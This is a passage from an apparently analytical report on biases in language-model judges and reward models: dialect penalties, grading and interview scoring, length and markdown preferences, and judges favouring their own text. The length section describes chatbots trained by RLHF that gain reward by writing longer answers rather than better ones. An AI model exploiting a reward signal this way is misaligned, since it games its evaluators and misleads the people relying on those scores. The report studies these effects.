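The newest model in that study is a 2023 version of GPT-4, so its conviction rates are out of date, but newer models still show the bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate two versions of the same tweets, one in African American English, from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. All three models rated the African American English version worse on nearly every trait. When the models saw one tweet at a time, most of the gaps were small to moderate. The largest were for being articulate, incoherent or unsophisticated, and the gap for determination was close to zero. Showing both versions side by side widened the gaps, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3, although some other Llama models did not consistently show this increase.

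Telling the models which dialect they were reading often made the side-by-side ratings worse. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) also found that an explicit label increased the bias, in a test of seven regional dialects such as Bavarian. The models tested by Hofmann and colleagues responded more favorably when the prompt was explicit, but those prompts named a race, while the later studies named a dialect. A model may well have learned to speak respectfully of African Americans without learning anything about African American English.

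Other evidence suggests that the effect on individual words is small. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on 260 sentences, with prompts about choosing a tenant, neighbour or roommate. For African American English, the average log probability ratio (q) across negative adjectives was 0.154, which means these adjectives were about 17% more likely after the dialect version. The dialect effects were only modestly larger than those in a control that replaced the dialect with a trivial difference, such as liking red or liking blue.

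The same study included two Nigerian varieties. Nigerian Pidgin attracted more negative adjectives than standard American English, especially "foreign" for a neighbour and "corrupt" for a tenant. Nigerian Standard English, the formal variety, attracted fewer. Abdullah and Orji conclude that prestige matters separately from nationality and race. However, a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, and some of the results don't look like stereotypes. Pidgin made the models more likely to describe a roommate as "loud", but it increased the likelihood of "quiet" by almost as much. The penalties were also larger for varieties that were less predictable to the models, so unfamiliarity may account for part of them.

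None of these tests includes the leading commercial models of 2026. They show that the bias persisted in later, better-trained models, but not how strong it is in current screening products.

### Student answers and job interviews

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) tested whether phrasing affects the grades models give. They wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer with grammar errors, in informal language and in the phrasing of a non-native speaker, producing 180 altered answers with the same content. One informal solution to an equation ends "then just divide by 2 and boom x = 4". Two open models graded the original and altered answers from 1 to 10, with instructions to ignore grammar, spelling, style and non-standard English.

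The table shows the average number of points that the essays lost.

| Rewrite | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six penalties were statistically significant. Llama deducted about two points from almost every essay for informal language, with a standard deviation of only about 0.45 points. In mathematics and programming, only one of the twelve penalties was significant. Qwen deducted 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics, but one significant result in twelve tests could be due to chance.

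Similarly, source labels had larger effects on judgments of stories than on judgments of factual explanations. Both cues mattered more when the judge had little it could check.

The experiment has two weaknesses. Jadhav and colleagues wrote and altered the answers themselves, and slang may have made an argumentative essay less precise, which it would not do to an equation. Every run also included the instruction to ignore style, so the results show that the instruction failed to remove the penalty, but not whether it reduced it.

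Models are similarly sensitive to phrasing when they score interview answers. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) had seven models score pairs of answers with the same content, one plain and one with hedges such as "I think" and "perhaps". The hedged answers averaged 2.610 on a five-point scale, about 20% lower than the plain answers' 3.276. The researchers treat hedging as a sign of gender, but they cite rates of 22.1 hedges per thousand words for women in interviews and 20.3 for men, so a penalty on hedges would affect both groups almost equally.

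*Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash score transcripts of real interviews, 100 from India and 100 from the UK, with names and places removed. The Indian transcripts scored lower on every measure, including hireability. Putting different Indian names on the Indian transcripts, to suggest another gender, caste or region, had no significant effect, so an audit that changed only names would have missed the gap between the Indian and UK scores.

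Rao and colleagues did not match the content of the interviews between the two groups, however. The Indian group were students aged 18 to 23 from one university, while the UK group were mostly older and spoke English as a first language. A small speech-recognition model produced the transcripts and may have made more mistakes with Indian accents. The gap remained after controlling for sentence length, vocabulary and readability, but some of it could still reflect better answers.

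### Dialect in reward models

Dialect also affects reward models, which score outputs during training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used RewardBench, a benchmark in which every prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. A reward model is correct when it scores the better answer higher. Mire and colleagues removed the programming questions, leaving 1,843 items, and used a set of rules to convert the prompts and both answers into African American English. Ten rules changed the grammar, for example by dropping "is", and ten changed spellings to match pronunciation.

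Accuracy fell in all seventeen reward models, and the drop was significant in twelve. The average drop was 4 percentage points and the largest was 7. One model correctly scored a refusal above the answer "1234" when a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, but it scored "1234" higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

Poorer comprehension explains this fall in accuracy better than a fixed penalty for the dialect would. Both answers were in African American English, so such a penalty would have lowered both scores equally and left the winner unchanged. Chat models also comprehend the dialect less well. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of a set of reasoning problems in standard English and 88.0% of the same problems in African American English.

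Mire and colleagues compared the scores models gave to the same answer in standard English and African American English. All seventeen models scored standard English higher, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations of the difference in scores. But on 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly tweets, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference.

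The strong preference in the first test may partly reflect clumsy conversion. Students who spoke the dialect rated the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural, and one converted answer contains the word "uploat". The second test has a different problem, because the models scored the tweets without a prompt, which is far from what their developers trained them to do. Mire and colleagues put more weight on the converted texts. Reward models seem to penalise rule-generated African American English and to vary in their response to the real dialect.

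Yang's results for ten newer reward models are also mixed. Each model scored the same correct answer twice, once after a question in standard English and once after the same question in African American English. The gap is the first score minus the second, so a positive gap means the answer scored higher after the standard English question.

| Type of question | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
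| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

Five of the reward models significantly favoured standard English overall, three favoured African American English, and two showed no clear lean. The starting model also mattered. A reward model that the research institute Ai2 built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B favoured standard English by 0.41, while one it built on the instruction-tuned version favoured African American English by 0.19. All the task effects are small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation, and the averages give extra weight to reward models that use a wide range of scores.

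Yang then scored single tokens (words or word fragments) as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Tokens found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored 0.55 higher on average than tokens found only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The two sets differ in meaning, and "regardless" is a strange answer to that question, so this is weak evidence that reward models score dialect higher. But it is evidence against the idea that they simply give lower scores to a list of dialect words.

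Chat models that compare answers may behave differently from reward models, and the closest evidence on them comes from studies that change the language rather than the dialect. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) translated a benchmark of paired answers into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English, and four judges changed 10.7 to 14.4% of their choices. When two answers were translations of each other, the judges usually declared a tie, but when they did choose, they more often chose the Chinese answer. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), by contrast, found that judges mostly favoured English answers when the question was in English. As with dialect, changing the wording reliably changes some verdicts, but the direction of the change depends on the set-up.

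### From one model's scores to the next model's writing

Dialect is the closest link between judging humans and judging models because a sentence has the same grammar and spelling in a cover letter as in a chatbot's answer. A reward model that penalizes dialect also trains other models, and the strength of that training effect depends on where the dialect appears.

With the usual penalty for drifting from the original chatbot, ideal RLHF training would change the starting probability P₀ of answer y to prompt x into

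P(y | x) ∝ P₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If a question in African American English lowers the score of every answer by the same amount, that amount cancels out and the chatbot learns nothing from it. The gaps in Yang's table therefore don't by themselves teach a chatbot to avoid the dialect.

A modest preference in the reward model can almost eliminate a way of writing, because a difference in score between two versions of an answer does not cancel out in training. Suppose a chatbot would reply in African American English one time in ten before training with the reward model, which scores those replies 0.4 lower than the same replies in standard English, and β is 0.1. Training then reduces the odds of a dialect reply by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, so only about one reply in 490 is still in the dialect.

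Mire and colleagues found that all seventeen reward models they tested gave higher scores to replies in standard English, even when the prompt was in African American English, although these were again converted texts. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) found that chatbots could recognise features of the dialect but overwhelmingly continued conversations in mainstream English. Reward models may have contributed to this, but most of the text that chatbots learn from is in standard English anyway.

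It is less certain that the loop extends to judging people. Training a chatbot not to write in a dialect does not necessarily teach it to judge the dialect's speakers more harshly. GPT-2 showed this prejudice without any training on human feedback, and the prejudice was about as strong in GPT-3.5 as in GPT-3. Reward models and résumé screeners probably both pick it up from pretraining text, and feedback training then fails to correct it.

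### When a penalty is fair

Some tasks require standard English. An examiner in an English test should mark down a missing article, and an employer hiring a copy editor can reasonably do the same. Whether dialect is a cue, meaning a feature that should not affect the verdict, depends on what the judge has to measure.

Bias is clearest where style should not affect the judgment. Jadhav and colleagues told the graders to ignore style, so every point deducted for it was an error under those instructions. Nothing could justify convicting defendants more often because they say "be" instead of "am". The ratings that Kondapally and colleagues collected are more mixed. A tweet's spelling may be relevant to how sophisticated the writing is, but not to whether the writer is lazy. Hedging is harder to classify, because "I think" sometimes signals real doubt and sometimes only politeness.

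When a judge is assessing English, among other things, average scores should not be expected to match across first-language groups. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) points out that these groups differ in their actual command of English. The usual check is therefore to compare the model's scores with human ratings of the same essays, group by group. The paper describes a study by Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) in which a version of GPT-3.5 trained for essay scoring was more lenient than human raters towards Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers. The scoring was unfair because the leniency was unequal, with German speakers benefiting most.

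Human ratings are a weaker standard for testing how models judge African American English, because people share the prejudice against it. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners found a man giving an alibi less trustworthy and more criminal when he spoke the dialect. A model could agree perfectly with such raters and still be biased.

A chatbot's users should judge which dialect it replies in. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. A reward model that scores standard English replies higher may therefore match what some of these users want. Their preference would not justify giving a lower score to an applicant who writes in African American English.

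## Length and formatting

Length is harder to separate from quality than a name or writing style is, because a longer answer often contains more. Researchers can swap the name on a résumé without changing the applicant's qualifications, or rewrite a maths solution in informal English without changing the maths. But a judge that picks the longer of two answers may be picking it because it is better or just because it has more words. Most disagreements about length bias come from how researchers try to tell these two explanations apart.

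### From a mild preference to much longer answers

Chatbots tend to write longer responses after RLHF. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced this to the reward models, whereas earlier researchers had mostly dismissed it as a quirk of the training algorithm. Singhal and Xu's team trained reward models on three sets of preferences and used each one to train a chatbot built on Llama-7B, a small early model from Meta.

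| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | Human raters | Upvotes on a technical forum | Generated automatically |
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
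| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Human raters had a mild preference for longer answers. WebGPT's raters chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time. The highest figure, for RLCD, doesn't reflect human preference, because a program labelled those pairs by asking a model for good and bad answers.

The reward models turned this mild preference into a strong one. When the WebGPT reward model scored eight answers to the same question, its scores correlated with length at 0.72. It was only about six percentage points more accurate than a rule of always picking the longer answer, so it had learned little else. Singhal and colleagues also followed individual pairs through training. The reward models' confidence stayed low on most pairs. When it became high, they usually favoured the longer answer, including in most of the cases where they were confident and wrong.

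Training the chatbot then rewarded it for writing more. To separate length from other improvements, the researchers grouped answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared the average reward within each band before and after training. On WebGPT, reward barely rose within the bands, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers. More of the gain on Stack came from other improvements, possibly because its answers were already close to the maximum length.

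The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored content:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The length-only reward depends on a target length L, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, so an answer of 156 tokens scored 1 and an answer of 78 tokens scored 0.5. Language models, used in place of human judges, compared the trained chatbots with the same chatbots before this training. Chatbots trained on length alone won 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, and those trained with the real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%.

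Singhal and colleagues point out that the model judges may themselves have favored long answers, but this can't be the whole explanation. The longest of eight answers from the untrained WebGPT chatbot averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the chatbot trained on length alone won 56% with answers averaging 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for straying from the starting point kept the trained chatbot from repeating itself, so it had to add description to reach the target length.

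Unbalanced preference data explain only part of the problem. When the researchers removed pairs until longer answers had no advantage, the WebGPT reward model's correlation with length fell to −0.13, but its accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. These were small models from 2023, and current reward models may have learned more about quality.

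### Longer answers in ordinary comparisons

More recent evidence shows that judges choose longer answers somewhat more often than people do. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages and gave the same pairs to twelve judges. People chose the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons and the judges in 64.9%. Ten of the twelve judges were above the human rate.

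This excess came from pairs with large differences in length. On overall quality, judges and people chose the longer answer equally often when the lengths differed by less than a quarter. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. The excess was 6.5 points when the question was which answer sounded more natural, and 1.4 points when it was which answer better met the request.

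Mikhailov and colleagues note that length and content vary together in these pairs, so the excess could also reflect a stronger preference for detail. The human rate is not a neutral baseline either. If people choose some long answers only because those answers look thorough, a judge that matched people exactly would share their bias.

Comparisons without human verdicts are even harder to interpret. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical answers, found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. In multi-turn conversations, the difference was 1.66 to 3.00 places. The analysis compared answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, and controlled for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared. It did not control for the quality of the medical advice, which may well have been better in the longer answers.

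One way to allow for quality is to check where a judge makes its mistakes. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), which is about judges of answers to questions about images, defines length bias as

accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter

A judge that is right 80% of the time when the longer answer is better and 60% of the time when the shorter one is better has a length bias of 20 points. A judge that is equally accurate in both cases has a length bias of zero, even if most of the better answers are long. The measure still relies on someone having correctly identified the better answer.

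### Padding an answer, then cutting one short

*Judging the Judges* tests length bias more directly. Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 50 questions and then expand each answer without introducing new facts, which raised the average length from 64 words to 178. Five judges released in 2024 and 2025 compared each pair and could declare a tie, as Soumik expected an unbiased judge to do. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to +1.

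A judge could do well on this test by favoring short answers. Soumik therefore added 25 pairs, each containing a complete answer and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. In these pairs the longer answer is better, so a good judge should choose it.

The table gives the results for both tests, along with a formatting test described below.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Chose complete over truncated | Preference for markdown |
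|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

Llama's score means it chose the longer answer 22 more times than the shorter one across 50 pairs. Claude chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one. A judge picking at random would typically score about 0.14 above or below zero over 50 pairs, so Claude's result is not good evidence that it prefers shorter answers. GPT-4o's result is also compatible with no preference, and Flash's is borderline. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly prefer longer answers.

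In the truncation test, Claude and GPT-4o chose the complete answer almost every time, so their low scores on the first test don't come from a habit of picking the shorter answer. The test is much less informative about Llama and the two Gemini models, because a judge that only counted words would also choose the complete answer.

In 16 of Soumik's 50 pairs, the answer that was meant to be padded came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored every verdict by actual length, but in those pairs the longer answer is the original, so choosing it doesn't show a preference for filler. The scores also depend on the prompt. GPT-4o's rose from −0.04 to +0.26 when Soumik asked it to reason step by step first.

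### Why another test found almost no length bias

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's, and reported a length bias below 0.011 for each. Llama 3.3-70B, which had the strongest preference for length in Soumik's test, scored 0.0011.

Norman and colleagues took existing pairs of answers from MT-Bench, the question set introduced by Zheng and colleagues, and calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, without padding any answers. In many such pairs one answer is plainly better, so a mild bias toward longer answers would rarely change the verdict. The answers in each of Soumik's pairs had nearly the same content, so there was little else to outweigh a difference in length. A judge could therefore show a strong length bias on Soumik's test and a weak one on the MT-Bench pairs.

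This explains why the second figure is smaller, but not why it is so close to zero. In the *PRIMEAPE* comparisons, which also used natural pairs, judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time. If all the differences in length were the same size, that rate would correspond to a correlation of about 0.3. The two studies share four judges.

The reported correlations are smaller than chance would usually produce. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons, and in a sample of that size two unrelated quantities typically correlate at around 0.02, positive or negative. For 17 of the 21 judges, the reported figure is below 0.005. The 21 results are not independent, because the judges all read the same pairs, but something in the calculation may be cancelling out a real relationship. Norman and colleagues caution that they used one prompt and one measure, and they don't claim that length bias has gone.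 Their result is weak evidence against the padding test.

### Headings, bullets and bold type

The judges in Soumik's study had a stronger and more consistent preference for formatting than for length. Soumik presented 50 answers as plain prose and in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. Each pair appeared in both orders. All five judges preferred markdown, four of them strongly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest preference at +0.76.

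Readers might prefer markdown too, because it is easier to scan. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would rather use. They chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 3.3-70B 73% and GPT-4o 53%.

Two readers, one of them the researcher, are a very small sample. With a margin of error of about 13 points, the human rate could be as high as 70%, which is close to Llama's figure but far below those of Claude and the Gemini models. The two readers also agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. That supports Soumik's view that the two versions are about equally good. If they are, a judge that almost always picks the same one is biased.

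The preference for markdown varied by subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time for mathematics and reasoning questions, but in creative writing Claude had no preference and Gemini's fell to +0.25. GPT-4o preferred plain prose for creative writing (−0.45). Each of these figures comes from only ten questions. Headings and lists probably help in a technical answer and get in the way of a story, so some of this preference may be good judgment applied too rigidly.

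Preferences for length and formatting seem to be separate. Claude had no measurable preference for longer answers but a strong one for markdown, while Llama had the strongest preference for length and a moderate one for markdown. Correcting for length alone, as AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate does, would therefore leave much of the formatting bias in place.

### When the question is about wordiness itself

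Model judges' ratings of verbosity also closely follow answer length. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) collected 2,500 answers to everyday prompts from 25 models. Three model judges rated all the answers for verbosity, defined as unrequested extras such as disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help, and 151 people rated a subset. Across the 25 models, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated with average word count at 0.87, and people's at 0.44.

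These ratings measure verbosity rather than quality, so it is reasonable for them to correlate strongly with word count, except when an answer is long because the question requires it. Noise in the human ratings also explains part of the gap between judges and people. People rated 300 of the answers, and their average verbosity scores had a reliability of 0.31, where 1 would mean that one half of the ratings perfectly predicted the other. Scores that noisy can't have a correlation above about 0.56 with any other measure. Correcting for this raises the human correlation with word count from 0.44 to about 0.79, not far below that of the judges.

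The same judges also rated how well each answer adapted to and engaged with the user, which is closer to quality. Across the 2,500 answers, this responsiveness rating correlated only weakly with length, markdown and exclamation marks (0.16 or less). Contreras did not use padded answers, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that these judges treat longer text as better whatever the question.

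### Essays and résumés

When models judge people, the best evidence on length comes from student essays. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) had open models grade three collections of essays that people had already graded. It compared how closely the human scores and those of the strongest grader, Llama 3.1 70B, followed word count.

| Essays | Human scores and length | Llama's scores and length |
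|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0: US students in grades 6–10, one overall score | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS: learners of English, three separate scores | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE: learners of English, six separate scores | 0.18 | 0.33 |

On ASAP 2.0, length accounts for about half of the variation in human scores (0.71² ≈ 0.50) and about 22% of the variation in the model's. Kucia and colleagues conclude that the model kept more strictly to the content criteria, while people confused length with quality. In an earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, Kundu and Barbosa (2024) similarly report that human graders tended to give higher grades to longer essays with more linking words despite spelling and grammar mistakes, whereas ChatGPT and Llama marked the mistakes down.

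The ASAP result may mean that the model relied on length about as much as people did but graded less consistently. Its agreement with the human scores was about 0.6 at best, where 1 is perfect. If we treat that figure as a correlation and assume the model's scores were the human scores plus random errors, they would correlate with length at about 0.6 × 0.71, or 0.43. This is close to the 0.47 that Kucia and colleagues observed.

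The same reasoning makes the ELLIPSE result look worse for the model. Even a perfect copy of the human scores would correlate with length at only 0.18, and adding errors would lower that figure. The model reached 0.33, so it was responding to length, or to something correlated with it, more than people were. Five of the six ELLIPSE scores concern language features such as grammar and vocabulary, which should depend little on word count.

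None of this proves that either grader was biased, because a student who writes more under exam conditions may have more to argue, and a learner who writes more may be more fluent. Kucia and colleagues studied essays as students wrote them, so their correlations, like those from the natural pairs of chatbot answers, can't separate the effect of length from that of quality. Their clearest finding about bias is that Llama scored grammar and conventions on ELLIPSE about one point lower than people did on a five-point scale. A grader like this could disadvantage learners whatever the length of their essays, much as the graders in Jadhav and colleagues' study penalised non-native phrasing.

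There is less evidence on résumés. Wilson and Caliskan shortened résumés drastically, but they were testing how names affect the ranking, not whether longer résumés do better. Kharchenko and colleagues tested interview answers with hedges that added words but no content, and these scored lower than the plain answers. A preference for padding would have the opposite effect, but the lower scores may also reflect that hedges make a speaker sound less certain.

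Soumik's design would transfer easily to hiring. An auditor could write 200-word and 500-word descriptions of the same career, plus a third that omits half of the jobs. A fair screener should score the first two equally and the third lower.

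## Self-preference and the preference for machine-written text

Developers often use one model both to write answers and to judge them. Many job applicants draft their résumés with the same few chatbots that employers use for screening. If model judges favour their own text, developers will overrate their own models, and applicants will gain an advantage by guessing which chatbot the employer uses. Most studies find that judges often choose their own answers, but researchers disagree about why and about how much of this is bias.

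### Recognition or familiarity

One explanation for self-preference is that the judge recognises its own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested this on summaries in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They trained models further on a small number of examples, which made the models much better at telling their own summaries from others. By varying this training, they found that self-preference rose linearly with the ability to recognise one's own text. They call this initial evidence, and none of the confounders they checked explained the relationship.

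The other explanation is that the judge likes text it finds familiar. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured familiarity by perplexity. For a text of n tokens, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next,

perplexity = e^(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

A text's perplexity is higher when the model finds its tokens less likely. It is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives every token one tenth. Wataoka and colleagues found that GPT-4 significantly favoured its own output, and that models gave low-perplexity text higher scores than people did, whether or not the models had written it. On this view, self-preference is a side effect of favouring low-perplexity text. A model writes by picking tokens it considers likely, so its own output usually has among the lowest perplexity of any text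 it judges.

That overlap makes the explanations hard to separate, but their predictions differ. If familiarity is the cause, a judge should not prefer its own text to equally predictable text by someone else. It should still prefer its own if the cause is recognition, and in that case telling the judge that it wrote a text should raise the score even when this is false.

### Testing both on answers with known faults

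Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models answer questions and then judge all the answers against yes-or-no criteria. Some criteria came from an instruction-following test, such as "no commas", and others were tests that a computer program had to pass. Software could check all of these, so every verdict was either right or wrong. For each judge they calculated

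ratio = rate of wrong passes for its own answers / average rate of wrong passes for unrelated models' answers

where a wrong pass means accepting a criterion that the answer failed. A judge that is lenient towards everyone scores 1. On instruction-following, eleven of the twelve judges scored above 1, but only two did so significantly. On programming most were significantly above 1, and GPT-5 scored about 20. GPT-5 got 97% of its programming verdicts right, so even this enormous ratio describes a small share of them.

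Pombal and colleagues then tested the familiarity explanation on the nine open-weight judges, whose token probabilities they could read. They sorted all the answers by their perplexity to each judge and examined the quarter with the lowest perplexity, which were the most familiar. If familiarity were the full explanation, the ratio there would be near 1. It was 1.48 for programming but only 1.03 for HealthBench, a test of medical chat. The programming result counts against familiarity as a full explanation, though a quarter is wide enough that a judge's own answers may still have been the most familiar ones in it.

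To test recognition, the researchers asked each judge whether it had written each answer. On programming, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own answers that it correctly claimed and 0.72 for those it did not claim. Judges were therefore harder on their own unrecognised work than on other models' work. This is good evidence that recognition contributes to self-preference, but recognition was not randomly assigned. A judge may be more likely to claim code that looks correct to it, and the same impression would also lead it to pass incorrect code.

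### What happens when the judge is told who wrote it

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* varied the judge's belief about authorship directly. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a pool of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeated this 30 times. The same ten models then rated the selections from 1 to 7. Because the sentences were ready-made, no model's writing style could influence the ratings. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

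Without labels, seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average than other models' selections. Much of this preference was justified. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher, but nearly every other judge also ranked them among the best. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, a preference of 0.18 points remained. It fell to 0.003 points when the researchers left out two judges that each gave two neighbouring scores at least 81% of the time.

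The researchers then told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of these labels were false. The "own" label raised the average rating by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, and the true source made no difference. Six of the ten judges both marked up work labelled as their own and marked down work labelled as another model's. In a repeat with 90 research proposals, rated out of 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1.

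The paper presents all this as support for recognition over familiarity. The labels show that telling judges they wrote a text changes their ratings, which familiarity can't explain, but not that judges recognize their own text without being told. The unlabelled ratings are also a weak test of familiarity, because every selection drew on the same ready-made sentences and Wataoka's familiarity account is about wording.

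### Wrong answers by the judge and by others

A strong model's answers are often better than its rivals', so a judge that chooses its own may be right. Researchers usually check this by comparing the judge's verdicts with an independent standard. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used three other models as that standard and found that the answers' style and the data used in the judge's later training both affect self-preference.

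*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) argues that a confound remains even when researchers look only at cases where the judge's own answer is worse. If a model got a question wrong, the question is probably hard for it, and it will be bad at judging answers to it. It may vote for wrong answers quite often, no matter who wrote them.

Their baseline measures how often. Suppose judge J and another model K both answered a question wrongly, while model R answered it correctly. J compares its own answer with R's, and separately compares K's answer with R's. Self-preference is

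P(J votes for its own wrong answer over R's) − P(J votes for K's wrong answer over R's)

averaged over many questions. On open-ended tasks, where no answer is strictly wrong, J's and K's answers must both be worse than R's according to neutral judges.

Two results from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, show why a model's judgments of its own wrong answers should be compared with its judgments of other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 35.5% chance of winning, but the chance it gave other models' wrong answers differed by only 0.3 points, so it showed almost no self-preference. Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers a 65.4% chance and other models' about 42%, a self-preference of 23.3 points.

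Across 37,448 comparisons, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported. Half of the experiments lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no self-preference or a negative value. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the news-summary task from Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior summaries.

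Negative results like these pull the average down, so 10.4% doesn't mean that every judge has a small bias. Qwen 2.5 72B kept a preference of about 20 points on both mathematics and MMLU. More self-preference remained on tasks such as truthfulness and open-ended instructions than on mathematics as a whole, and larger models tended to keep more of it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of nearly equal quality and likewise found that the more capable of its 20 models were often no fairer, and sometimes less fair.

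A judge J might also vote for its own wrong answer because it still rates that answer as correct. This reason would not apply to K's answer if K made a different mistake. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by keeping only the cases where K gave the same wrong answer as J. The results were consistent, though less precise.

Pombal and colleagues' ratios avoid part of this problem because they compare a judge's errors on its own failures with its errors on other models' failures. Stronger models' failures may still be harder to spot. When the researchers grouped the programming answers by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio fell from 20 but stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and was zero in the easiest group.

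### Models from the same family

Some judges also favour answers from related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four families of open models, collecting 9,312 pairwise verdicts on 194 prompts from judges that never scored their own answers.

A better test of family bias is whether the Qwen judge favors Qwen's answers more than other families' judges do. Checking only whether the Qwen judge prefers Qwen's answers to those of other families confuses bias with answer quality. By that measure, Qwen appears very biased, at 16 points, and Yi appears unbiased, but Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest.

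| Family of the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The Llama difference reflects rounding. All four differences are significant, and the effect did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues controlled for people's judgments of which answer was better.

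Familiarity explains a good deal of this. Answers from the judge's own family had an average log probability of −0.69 per token, against −1.38 for other families, which corresponds to perplexities of about 2 and 4. When the researchers added this difference to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61% but remained significant. They warn against reading the 61% as the share caused by familiarity, because good writing might be easier to predict and also deserve more votes.

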